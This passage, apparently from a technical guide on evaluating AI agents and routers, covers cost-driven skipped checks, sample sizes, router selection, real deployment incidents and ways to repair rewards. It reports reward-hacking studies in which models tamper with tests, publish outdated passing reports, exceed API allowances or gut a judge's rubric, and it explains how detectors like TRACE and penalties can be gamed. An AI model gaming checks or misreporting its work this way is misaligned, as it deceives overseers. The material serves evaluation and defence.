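A system that still performs some checks may choose them badly. To test this, the evaluator compares it with a policy that performs the same number of checks at random. Suppose the trained account agent makes 10,000 lookups per 100,000 requests. Random lookups would cover a tenth of the slice and prevent 36 of the 360 avoidable errors, for a failure rate of 3.64%. If the agent fails on 2.2% of the slice, it prevents 180 errors, five times as many as random lookups would. If it fails on 4.0%, all its lookups fall on requests where they cannot help, and the company should find out why it chooses those requests. If an agent makes no lookups, neither does its matched random policy, so the comparison cannot be used to evaluate it.

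For a router with two models, the random policy calls the frontier model with probability

p = (router's average cost − small model's cost) / (frontier model's cost − small model's cost)

At the invented prices, a router that spends 0.348 cents per request gives p = (0.348 − 0.06) / 1.44 = 0.2, so random choice at the same spend would send 20% of requests to the frontier model. If the small model is right 80% of the time and the frontier model 90%, random choice scores 82%. A router that also scores 82% has shown no skill at telling requests apart, so better prediction is more likely to help than a different λ. A score below 82% does not prove gaming either, since a poor set of models was the likelier cause in the commercial-router comparison.

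Comparing the two policies request by request gives a more precise estimate, because requests that both send to the same model cancel out. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the margin of error was 1.1 points for one setting of the router Nadir, which often chose the same model as its random baseline, and 2.8 points for the router Orca. The result can also depend on how researchers charge for answers. Sending each source of questions to a fixed model beat random routing at the two lowest budgets when the researchers charged the actual cost of each answer, but tied or lost when they charged each model's average cost. This suggests that much of the apparent skill came from escalating requests with short answers.

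### Why TRACE would probably miss a skipped lookup

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE), a detector that needs neither hidden tests nor a second model. It assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than doing the task. The evaluator cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward from the training grader at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

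| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Loophole | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

(Invented rewards.)

A response counts as hacking if its TRACE score is above the model's average before training. To test the method, the researchers trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes. One loophole put the correct answer in the problem's ID, and another made the grader accept any negative number. For the leaked answers, they labelled a response as hacking if the model failed once they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one.

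With a small model and leaked answers in mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score near the maximum of 1.0. A much larger model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7, because the reasoning looked plausible. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, later obtained weaker results for TRACE while testing their own detector. TRACE scored about 0.6 on programming and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 early in mathematics training, when a warning would be most useful.

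TRACE flags rewards that come too early, but most account changes earn their reward early for legitimate reasons. Even in the slice, an agent that must act before any lookup is right 96% of the time, so the curve starts near the top whether or not the agent would have opened the record. Planted faults do not solve this. If the training grader does not detect the errors, both agents earn the full reward at every cut. If it does, the agent that skips the lookup earns nothing at any cut and gets the lowest possible TRACE score, so it appears less likely to be gaming than the agent that checks.

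The method also works only if the model writes reasoning that can be cut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues left one model out of a programming test because it had learned to exploit the grader without writing any reasoning. An agent trained for speed may do the same.

### From an observed pattern to the next test

The table assumes that a person has already confirmed a sample of the failures, except in the first two rows.

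| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A person disagrees with the grader on many failures | Wrong grader | Correct the grader and rescore both versions |
| The difference between versions changes a lot when the test is repeated | Noise | Test more requests |
| A forced lookup restores 0.4% | The agent skips a check that works | Train a sibling without the cost term |
| A forced lookup leaves 4.0%, and the earlier version also fails at 4.0% on old requests | Broken lookup tool | Read the records that the tool returned |
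| A forced lookup leaves 4.0%, but the earlier version fails at 0.4% | The trained agent does not use the record | Paste the correct record into the request |
| The sibling fails at 0.4% and the cost-trained agent at 4.0% | The cost term | Confirm that the training score rose |
| The sibling also fails at 4.0% | Another part of training | Vary the data and the reward's other terms one at a time |
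| Both versions fail more on new requests only | Changed traffic | Find what information the new requests need |
| Only the trained agent fails more on new requests | Reliance on a cue that has disappeared | Restore the cue in copies of the new requests |
| Overall errors rise but the rate in the slice does not | The slice has grown | Measure its share of live requests |
| The system does no better than random checks at matched cost | It cannot tell which requests need the check | Run the check on a random sample of requests it skipped |

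## How many cases to test, when to deploy and what to sample afterwards

The company tested 1,000 requests per version, which was more than it needed. About 256 requests per version from the check-relevant slice are enough to detect a rise in failures from 0.4% to 4.0%. Detecting the same harm from the error rate across all requests alone could take more than 50,000.

### Sample size inside and outside the slice

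The usual formula for comparing two failure rates is

n = (z1 + z2)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here n is the number of cases per version, and p1 and p2 are the failure rates. The value of z1 limits false alarms. At 1.96, the test reports a difference that doesn't exist 5% of the time. The value of z2 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and 0.84 gives 80%. With these values, (z1 + z2)² is 7.84, so for the slice

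n = 7.84 × (0.003984 + 0.0384) / 0.036² ≈ 256

If the agent also gets 5% of the requests outside the slice wrong, for reasons unrelated to lookups, overall failures rise from 4.54% to 4.90%, and the formula gives about 54,400 requests per version. Because the slice is a tenth of the traffic, the difference in failure rates is a tenth as large, which multiplies n by 100. The unrelated failures also roughly double the variance, which roughly doubles n again.

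| Cases | Failures before | Failures after | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice only | 0.4% | 4.0% | 256 |
| All requests | 4.54% | 4.90% | 54,400 |
| Planted faults | 10% | 20% | 196 |
| Planted faults | 10% | 15% | 682 |

An agent that always looks things up fails on 10% of the planted faults, so with 200 pairs the company can detect a rise to 20% but would often miss a rise to 15%.

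Running both versions on the same requests reduces these numbers, because requests on which both fail no longer add noise. In the best case, the trained agent repeats all the earlier version's failures and adds new ones on a fraction d of requests. The test then needs about 7.84 × (1 − d) / d requests, which is 210 for the slice and 2,170 for all requests. The actual reduction is smaller because a language model can fail on a request once and succeed the next time.

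Repeating the same cases gives less information than running new ones. If ρ is the correlation between runs of one case, then r runs are worth r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ) separate cases. With ρ at 0.5, running 52 cases five times produces 260 results but only as much information as about 87 cases run once.

### What a test with few or no failures proves

The formula approximates the number of failures with a bell curve, which is inexact when failures are rare. In 256 requests, the earlier version should fail about once and the trained agent about ten times. Fisher's exact test, which works from the actual counts, would detect the rise about 77% of the time instead of 80%. For the difference to count as significant, the trained agent has to fail at least six times if the earlier version never fails, or at least eight times if the earlier version fails once.

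When a test shows no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. An agent with failure rate p passes all n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 50 clean cases, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 6%. The limit falls to 1.2% after 256 clean cases and to 0.4% after 750.

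The limit rises with each failure, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. Suppose the company will deploy an agent only if it can be 95% confident that failures in the slice are below 1%. A test of 300 cases then allows no failures, and an agent with a true failure rate of 0.4% would pass only 30% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the test allows 12 failures and that agent passes about 94% of the time. The company should fix the number of cases in advance, since adding cases until the agent passes would give a bad agent many chances to pass by luck.

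### Why the cheapest router that passes often fails later

A natural rule for an operator with several candidates is to audit them all on the same sample and deploy the cheapest one that meets the requirements. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this rule works.

The researchers used stored answers and costs from RouterBench, a public routing benchmark, for 19 kinds of task. Each router could send a request to a model or decline to answer it. A contract set in advance the maximum error rate among answered requests (30%, 50% or 70%) and the minimum share of requests to answer (40% or 60%). For each kind of task, they split the data at random 20 times, each time using 20% to build the routers, 20% for the audit, and 60% to test whether the chosen router met the contract.

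At least one router passed the audit in 91.82% of opportunities, and the rule deployed the cheapest one that passed. In 32.22% of those deployments, the router broke its contract on the fresh requests. The average violation was 3.15 percentage points and the median was 1.94. More than half of the violations came solely from answering too few requests. Under the contract with the lowest error limit and the higher answering requirement, 652 of 1,236 deployments failed.

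Two effects together cause these failures. Cheap routers tend to be close to the limits, because they save money by using weaker models or answering fewer requests. Also, as with the earlier choice among ten checkpoints, the cheapest router that passes tends to be one whose audit result was lucky.

Suppose a contract allows 10% wrong answers. Ten cheap routers each have a true error rate of 11%, and a more expensive one has a rate of 8%. In an audit of 400 requests, each cheap router has about a 29% chance of showing an error rate of 10% or less. If their results varied independently, at least one of them would pass 97% of the time, and the company would choose it over the 8% router because it costs less. Routers tested on the same requests tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance that at least one passes is between 29% and 97%.

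The 29% remains even when the router is chosen beforehand. Hu and colleagues selected a router on separate data and then audited only that one. The rule deployed a router in just 63.00% of opportunities, and 21.08% of those deployments still broke the contract.

This is selection error, which would arise even if no router had learned a shortcut. The RouterBench routers followed fixed rules based on features such as prompt length, and the researchers froze them before the audit, so they could not adapt to it. Testing on fresh requests reveals an estimate that was good by chance, because the same luck does not repeat, but it does not correct a grader that misses errors. If the company audited its account agent with the training grader, an agent that fails on 4.0% of the slice would appear to fail on 0.8% and could pass a 1% limit, no matter how careful the statistical analysis was.

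### Retain, replace or defer

Hu and colleagues propose a rule called Menu-Aware Routing Commitment (MARC), which asks for evidence that a router will keep its contract with room to spare. Its practical version, MARC-P, works in four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 new samples from the audit records, with replacement, and recalculate each router's error rate and share answered in every sample. This gives a pessimistic bound for each figure, at a nominal 90% confidence.
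2. Keep only routers whose pessimistic bounds clear both limits by at least 5 percentage points.
3. Among those, keep the ones that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest.
4. Choose the router with the most room to spare, adding its two margins together.

If the chosen router is also the cheapest one that passed the plain audit, MARC retains it. If it is a different router, MARC replaces the apparent winner with it. If no router passes the second step, MARC defers and deploys nothing.

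The table shows an invented audit of 400 requests, with a contract that allows 20% errors and requires answers to 80% of requests.

| Router | Cost per request | Errors (pessimistic) | Answered (pessimistic) | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 cents | 19% (21.8%) | 83% (80.6%) | −1.8 and 0.6 |
| B | 0.30 cents | 12% (14.2%) | 90% (88.1%) | 5.8 and 8.1 |
| C | 0.36 cents | 10% (12.0%) | 92% (90.3%) | 8.0 and 10.3 |
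| D | 0.50 cents | 6% (7.6%) | 95% (93.6%) | 12.4 and 13.6 |

All four pass the plain audit, so the cheapest-passer rule would deploy A. MARC-P rejects A for lack of room and D for its price. It replaces A with C, which costs 80% more than A. On RouterBench, MARC-P retained the apparent winner in 8.68% of opportunities, replaced it in 77.11% and deferred in 14.21%.

### MARC-P against a fixed margin

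A much simpler safeguard is to require every router to beat the measured limits by a fixed margin, without calculating any bounds.

| Rule | Deployed | Deployments that broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Fixed margin, 5 points | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Fixed margin, 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| Fixed margin, 15 points | 82.74% | 0.38% |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% |
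| Pareto Testing | 84.41% | 0.60% |
| Learn-then-Test | 78.38% | 0.12% |

(The fixed-margin rules also choose the router with the most room to spare among those within 25% of the lowest cost. Pareto Testing and Learn-then-Test are established methods with formal guarantees under their own assumptions.)

MARC-P falls between the 10-point and 15-point margins on both measures, so an operator can get most of the benefit just by requiring a wide margin. Much of MARC-P's success also comes from its fixed 5-point buffer. With average cost as the objective, 8.36% of deployments failed without the buffer and 0.89% failed with it.

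Calculated bounds have the advantage of widening when the audit is small. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with audits of different sizes. When the audit used 10% of the data, the 10-point margin deployed a router that later failed in 4.01% of opportunities, compared with 1.34% for MARC-P. At 40% of the data, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.44% and 0.42%. An operator who doesn't know whether an audit is large enough for a given margin therefore has a reason to prefer MARC-P.

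Reliability costs money under either rule. When the objective was average cost, routers chosen by MARC-P cost about 2.4 times as much per request as the cheapest passers, although the two rules did not deploy in exactly the same cases. Where both MARC-P and the 10-point margin deployed, their costs did not differ detectably. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on the cost of a broken contract. Hu and colleagues compared four rules under several hypothetical penalties for failure. The cheapest passer had the lowest total cost when the penalty was low, but when the penalty was a hundred times higher, its total cost was at least nine times that of MARC-P.

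The problem also appeared with learned routers. The researchers built 48 that estimate each model's suitability from similar past requests, and tested them on ten sets of tasks. Choosing the cheapest router that passed led to failures in 334 of 983 deployments, compared with 31 of 828 for MARC-P. MARC-P never deployed a router on two of the hardest sets, and its failures were slightly larger on average, at 7.1 points against 6.2.

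These experiments use random splits of stored benchmark data, so the fresh requests resemble the audit requests more closely than future traffic would. The margins suit contracts that tolerate error rates of 30% or more. A company that allows 1% failures in the slice cannot require a margin of 5 points, so it should use the exact limits described earlier.

### Failures that begin after the tests

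An audit cannot detect faults that enter the system later. In August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs, which lowered the quality of the responses. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. The fault was in the infrastructure and was not caused by a trained router.

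Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The sample-size formula helps explain why the problem was hard to detect. Suppose a misrouted request fails 15% of the time and any other request 5% (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of traffic is misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.08%, and detecting that rise takes about 1.2 million requests from each of the periods before and after the change. If 16% is misrouted, it takes about 3,300 from each. If the logs record which type of server handled each request, 137 requests from each type are enough, whatever share of traffic is misrouted.

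Routing was also "sticky", so after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Because these failures fall heavily on some users, an operator should also count failures per user or conversation.

Skipped checks need the same kind of record. A log normally lists only what an agent did, so a skipped lookup leaves no entry. The company's software should therefore log every available check and whether the agent performed it, along with the versions of the agent, models and tools, and whether the request appears to belong to the slice. If the share of slice requests with a lookup drops from 95% to 5%, the change is obvious within a few dozen requests, long before any customer complains.

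### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the operator takes a random sample of live requests and, for measurement only, performs the skipped check or calls the stronger model. When the account agent changes an account without a lookup, separate software opens the record as it stood at that moment, and a grader decides whether the change was right. The agent never sees the result. For a router, the operator also sends the request to the frontier model and grades both answers, which provides the comparison missing from the router's ordinary logs.

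The selection must be random. Complaints reveal only errors that customers notice, and reviewing the requests that the agent marked as doubtful misses those where it was confident but wrong. A random sample can still oversample the slice, provided the operator knows how likely each request was to be selected and weights the results accordingly.

Suppose the account agent has stopped looking up records, and the company can do 1,000 shadow runs for 100,000 requests. As in the earlier example, it can narrow the slice to 19,000 candidates. Lookups would have prevented 360 errors.

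| Sampling plan | Runs in the slice | Errors found on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all requests | 100 | 3.6 | 360 ± 190 |
| 5% of candidates and 50 of the other 81,000 | 500 | 18 | 360 ± 85 |

(The ranges are one standard error.)

In the weighted plan, each error among the candidates counts as 20 because the company sampled one candidate in 20. Without the weights, the company would report an error rate of 1.8%, five times the true rate of 0.36%. The company uses the 50 runs outside the candidates to check whether the list of candidates is complete. One error there would count as 1,620, which is far too imprecise for an estimate, but the error would be a good reason to look for requests that the list misses.

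Shadow lookups are cheap, but shadow calls to a stronger model may not be. At the invented prices given earlier, handling 100,000 requests costs $132 if the router escalates 5% of them. Running the frontier model on 1% of the requests that stayed on the small model adds about $14, or 11%. Grading also costs money, particularly if people do it.

Some checks, such as asking the customer to confirm a cancellation, cannot run in shadow mode because they change what happens next. The company instead has to make the agent ask on a random share of requests and compare outcomes, as in the forced-check experiments. Sampling also exposes personal records to more software and staff. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations and slowed its investigation, so an operator should decide before an incident who may read sampled requests.

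### Errors that surface late

The delay before errors surface makes the newest version look better than it is. Suppose again that 20% of wrong account changes come to light within a day, and 90% within three months. The old version made 40 wrong changes three months ago, and the company has now found 36 of them. The new version made 100 yesterday, and the company has found 20. A dashboard that compares 36 with 20 makes the new version look better. The company should compare the two versions at the same age. After one day, it had found 8 errors from the old version and 20 from the new one. Shadow runs avoid most of this delay, because the record usually shows at once that a change was wrong.

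Delay also matters for gradual rollouts, in which a company first gives a new version to a small share of users. If the account agent handles 100,000 requests a month and the new version receives a tenth of them, collecting 256 requests takes less than a day. The company must then wait for the errors to surface or use shadow runs.

Repeated testing creates false alarms. A company that tests for a rise every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Requiring significance at 0.1% each week keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but detecting real problems then takes more cases.

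### Faster defaults that passed internal tests

In a more closely related case from 2026, Anthropic deliberately reduced its coding agent's effort to save time. On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks in internal tests. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, and the company restored high effort as the default on April 7.

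People made this decision openly, knowing the measured trade-off, so it is neither a learned shortcut nor clearly a mistake in the tests. The tests may have measured the average loss correctly while users cared more about the difficult tasks, where effort matters most. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also introduced "adaptive thinking" in February, which lets the model decide how much reasoning each task needs. Because there were two changes to effort within a month, it is harder to tell which one a complaint is about.

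A later change gives clearer evidence about test coverage. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It now promises a broader set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that could trade intelligence for something else.

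### ChatGPT's router

ChatGPT's router is the best-known example of one that its operator withdrew. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users disliked losing control over that choice. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing.

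On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic model switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to the release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Cost may also have contributed. Soon after the router launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

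The company made this decision about its product. The router had not learned to avoid the expensive model and had in fact increased the use of reasoning. The case still matters for evaluation because daily use is an incomplete measure of what users get. People may leave because an answer is slow, but they may not notice that a fast answer is wrong. A company that judged the router by daily use alone could therefore remove a valuable check, just as training on an incomplete score can.

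The router had also been forwarding conversations that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, and the withdrawal ended this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. Those scores are relevant, but they don't show how the new default handles the live conversations that the router used to forward. An operator in this position could test these conversations as a separate slice by running both models on a sample of them, with strict privacy controls, before removing the forwarding.

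On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers as well, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Earlier that year, it had offered a setting that turned automatic switching on or off. The September 14 entry says that ChatGPT can still switch automatically "for safety purposes" but doesn't explain which situations that covers. At the end of October 2026, free and Go users could select an option called Think for harder questions, and Business workspaces still had a setting for automatic reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

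### When to test again

When the model behind the router or agent changes, the company has to rerun the full test, including the planted faults and their twins. It also has to relabel its cases, because the new model may need fewer checks or different ones. New prompts and tools can change behaviour just as much. So can changes to the servers, as the misrouted Claude requests showed.

A change in prices can change which escalations and lookups are worthwhile, even if the models stay the same. If the frontier model's price halved in the earlier example, the gain needed to justify escalation would fall from 14.4 to 6.9 percentage points. A router trained on the old prices would then wrongly keep requests on the small model when escalating would gain 10 points. If lookups became ten times cheaper, opening all 100,000 records would cost as much as 100 wrong changes and prevent 360. An agent that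 could not recognise the slice would then be wrong to skip every lookup, though this was the right choice at the old price.

A price change does not require new test runs if the system's decisions stay the same. The company can apply the new prices to its stored results and see whether another policy now does better. If it then changes λ or retrains the router, it needs to audit the new system on cases it did not use to make the change.

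## Repairing the reward while keeping the evaluation held out

Suppose the company has trained a second version of its agent without the penalty for lookups and confirmed that the penalty caused the original to skip them. It can now change the reward or stop letting the agent decide when to do a lookup. It will then want to rerun the held-out evaluation to check the repair, but the evaluation will already have helped shape the system it measures.

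### Four repairs and how an agent can game them

The best way to protect the lookup is to make it mandatory. The company's software blocks any account change until the agent has opened the customer's record, so the agent can't learn to skip that step, whatever the reward. The rule is worthwhile only if it is narrow, so it should cover the 19,000 candidates that contain the slice rather than all 100,000 requests.

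This rule guarantees that the agent makes the call, but not that it uses the result. An agent that opens all 19,000 records and ignores them leaves the company with 400 wrong changes and a lookup bill of 190, which is worse than having no rule. If the rule covers only cancellations, the agent may also avoid it by, for example, moving the customer to a free plan. In a stricter version, the software itself compares the address in the request with the one in the record and refuses the change if they differ.

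The company could instead stop charging for lookups. With a measured share of 0.2, a lookup in the slice then raises the training score by 0.0072 on average, so training favours it slightly. But the score no longer gives the agent any reason to avoid useless lookups, and opening every record costs the company 1,000. An agent might also replace paid calls with free ones, for example by opening dozens of records one at a time instead of paying for a search. Limiting free lookups per request reduces both problems. Removing the charge still offers no protection if the measured share is zero.

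A bonus can reward lookups only where they are needed, which is also the aim of the tool-necessity reward. S1-VL's changed reward, by contrast, rewards a tool call on any question. In the slice, skipping the lookup scores 0.01 − 0.0072 = 0.0028 higher, so any bonus above 0.0028 makes the lookup score higher. If the company can identify only the 19,000 candidates, the bonus must exceed 0.0062, because nearly half of the candidates lie outside the slice, where a lookup cannot help. The company should give the bonus once per request, since a bonus for every call would reward opening the same record repeatedly. If the training program infers need from attempts made without the tool, the agent may also be able to make more requests eligible for the bonus by failing more of those attempts.

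On a given request, a penalty of 0.003 for skipping a lookup has the same effect as a bonus of 0.003 for doing one, because training responds to the difference between the scores for the two actions. The effects differ when the agent can influence which requests count as needing a lookup. A bonus encourages it to increase the number of such requests, while a penalty encourages it to reduce them, which it could do by handing every doubtful request to a person or by leaving the account alone.

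### How large a penalty has to be

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, derives the minimum penalty for any rule that an agent can profit from breaking. Let C be the highest reward that an agent can earn while following the rules, and V the highest it can earn by breaking one. A penalty F on every run that breaks a rule leaves C unchanged and lowers V to V − F. Following the rules is then the better strategy when C > V − F, which means

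F > V − C

A smaller penalty reduces the reward for the violation but still leaves it as the best strategy. In one of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair a financial report and publish evidence that the current version passed its checks. No run that followed the rules could score above 0.947. One run published an outdated report and scored 1.000 after making about 21% of the repairs. The penalty for that violation must therefore exceed 0.053, and may need to be larger still, because 0.947 is only an upper limit on C.

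The formula assumes that the penalty applies to every violation. If the checker detects only a fraction c of them, the average penalty per violation is c × F, so F must exceed (V − C) / c. Shen's penalty of 1 is ample when the checker detects every violation, but it would be too small for the financial report if the checker detected fewer than 5.3% of them. For the account agent, the minimum penalty rises from 0.0028 to 0.014 if the software detects only a fifth of the skipped lookups in the slice.

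In practice, training may need a penalty larger than the minimum, because it compares the runs the agent actually produces. If the agent's rule-abiding runs average 0.5 and its rule-breaking runs score 1.0, a penalty of 0.053 has little effect. Shen's penalty is also the same for one violation as for ten, so an agent that has broken one rule loses no more reward by breaking others in the same run.

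### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Shen built more than 800 tasks that the agent can complete within the rules, but where some violation earns more than any run that follows them. Before accepting a task, the construction software confirms this by running one rule-following example and one violating example through the agent's own tools. The instructions state the rules in full, and the software records every violation, even if the agent later corrects it.

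In the API tasks, the agent completes jobs with its own computation and an allowance of requests to an outside service. If it exceeds the allowance, it gets more real work done and earns more reward. Shen trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on these and similar allocation tasks, with and without the penalty.

| Measure on held-out API tasks | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
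|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

(Each figure comes from 48 runs. A violation is profitable if the run earned more than any rule-abiding run could. The first three rows concern the tight allowance, and 1 is the maximum amount of work.)

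Under the tight allowance, the penalised agent did less work than the agent trained on task reward alone, because much of the latter's output depended on unauthorised requests. When the allowance grew, the penalised agent used it and almost caught up. So the penalty had not just taught it to avoid the outside service, which would have been an easy way to game the rule.

Making such conflicts rarer in the training data delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. After the same small amount of training, the rate of profitable violations on the API tasks was 81.3% when every training task contained a conflict and 18.8% when a quarter did. With continued training on the 25% mixture, the rate was 97.9% (47 of 48 runs) after 128 updates. Work under the larger allowance was perfect by then, so a test of productivity alone would have shown only an improvement.

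In another set of tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes a report showing that the current version passes. Any later edit makes the report outdated, but the agent can still select an old report that shows a pass, which breaks the rules. Agents trained only on the resulting score benefited from breaking this rule in all 48 runs, compared with one run for the starting model. They also did far less of the repair work, and on the version with looser rules, the measure of working repairs fell from 0.93 to 0.21.

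### Does the penalty carry over to other rules?

Shen tested the agents from the API and allocation training on 32 unseen tasks with a different kind of rule. The agent processes data and releases a result, but partway through, the owner changes the validation rule and later the terms of approval. Earlier reports or approvals no longer count, although the result is still correct. If the agent releases the result without renewing them, the final output does not show that it skipped a check.

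All three agents did all the real work. The starting model completed the task without a violation in 67.2% of runs, the agent trained on task reward alone in 53.1%, and the penalised agent in 89.1%. The 36-point gap between the two trained agents overstates what the penalty added, because about 14 points of it come from the decline caused by training on task reward alone. The penalised agent improved on the starting model by about 22 points.

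Most of the violations on these tasks were not profitable either. The agent trained on task reward alone broke a rule in 30 of 64 runs, but only 6 of those earned more than a rule-abiding run could. The other 24 violations may be oversights that training made more common. On a harder set of tasks, in which permission to use an outside vendor also changed, the penalty raised safe completion by less, from 45.3% to 56.3%.

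The penalty worked much better when it was present from the start of training. When Shen added it after the agent had learned the API shortcut, the agent still broke a rule in 34 of 48 runs, compared with 44 for an agent that continued on task reward alone. An agent trained with the penalty from the start broke a rule in 4 of 48 runs on a similar test. This fits the earlier point that training recovers slowly once a system rarely tries the better action. A company that finds skipped lookups late may do better to retrain from the version before cost training.

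These results come from one small model, with one trained agent for most conditions, in an environment that detects every violation. The API comparison uses new cases, but its grader is not independent because it applies the same kind of check that set the penalty in training. The 32 release tasks are better evidence, because the penalty had never covered reports or approvals.

### Penalties and cleaner training data

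In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared penalties with a repair made before reinforcement learning. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns two files, the solution and the test that checks it, and can alter both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check, never used in training, verifies the arithmetic.

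Much of the gaming began with the example solutions used for training. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 of them, and the researchers kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. Of the 15,599 they kept, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to tamper from reinforcement learning alone, but after it was trained on the kept solutions, the same reinforcement learning raised its tampering rate above 96%. Qwen3-8B showed a similarly large increase, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered.

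Removing the tampered examples before reinforcement learning kept the rate near zero throughout. The model then solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other repair the researchers tried. The account company could similarly delete example runs in which the agent changed an account in the slice without opening the record, including those the training grader marked correct.

The other successful repair kept the examples unchanged and penalised tampering during reinforcement learning. An honest pass earned 1, a failure 0, and a pass through tampering 1 − F, with F set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Tampering fell below 20%, and honest success continued to improve. Gaming also fell on programming benchmarks outside the training data. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the gamed share dropped from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. A language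 model identified the gaming, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

Under Shen's formula, none of these penalties fully removes the incentive to tamper. If the model must choose before trying the problem, honesty has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of solving the problem exceeds 1 − F, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. If it can try honestly first and tamper only after failing, tampering earns more at all three levels, because even the largest penalty leaves a reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for failing. In the paper's transcript for this model, it tries honestly, fails, and then tampers.

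Each repair needs different information. Cleaning the examples requires an exact check of correctness, but only once, as Khalifa and colleagues point out. A penalty requires a detector that runs on every training attempt. Their detector is simple because all tampering in their setup alters a file, so software can find it by comparing versions. A skipped lookup alters no file, so the company can penalise it only if it knows which requests needed a lookup.

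Telling the model not to tamper worked poorly. A mild instruction left honest success near 40%, and a stricter one reduced it to zero.

### Rules that a model judge cannot override

Mandatory checks can limit which changes a developer's training process may accept, just as they limit what an agent may do. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a language model's verdict should count as advice and that the final decision should follow fixed, mechanical rules.

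The argument comes from running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and the version that scores best is kept. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's output and silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. In another case, a data fault had reversed a label, and the rewriting model deleted correct tax rules to match the reversed label.

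Wahi now recommends a design in which a proposed change must first pass mechanical checks, for instance that the output format is intact and that the new text contains no instruction to read files. A model judge then reviews the change but cannot override a rejection by the mechanical checks. Finally, the software applies the change, reruns the training cases, and restores the old version if the pass rate falls.

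Over about 50 rounds, these gates recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, which supports giving the judge less authority. The total is less informative because there was no comparison run without the gates, and the paper elsewhere credits one of the 13, the placeholder incident, to a human reviewer.

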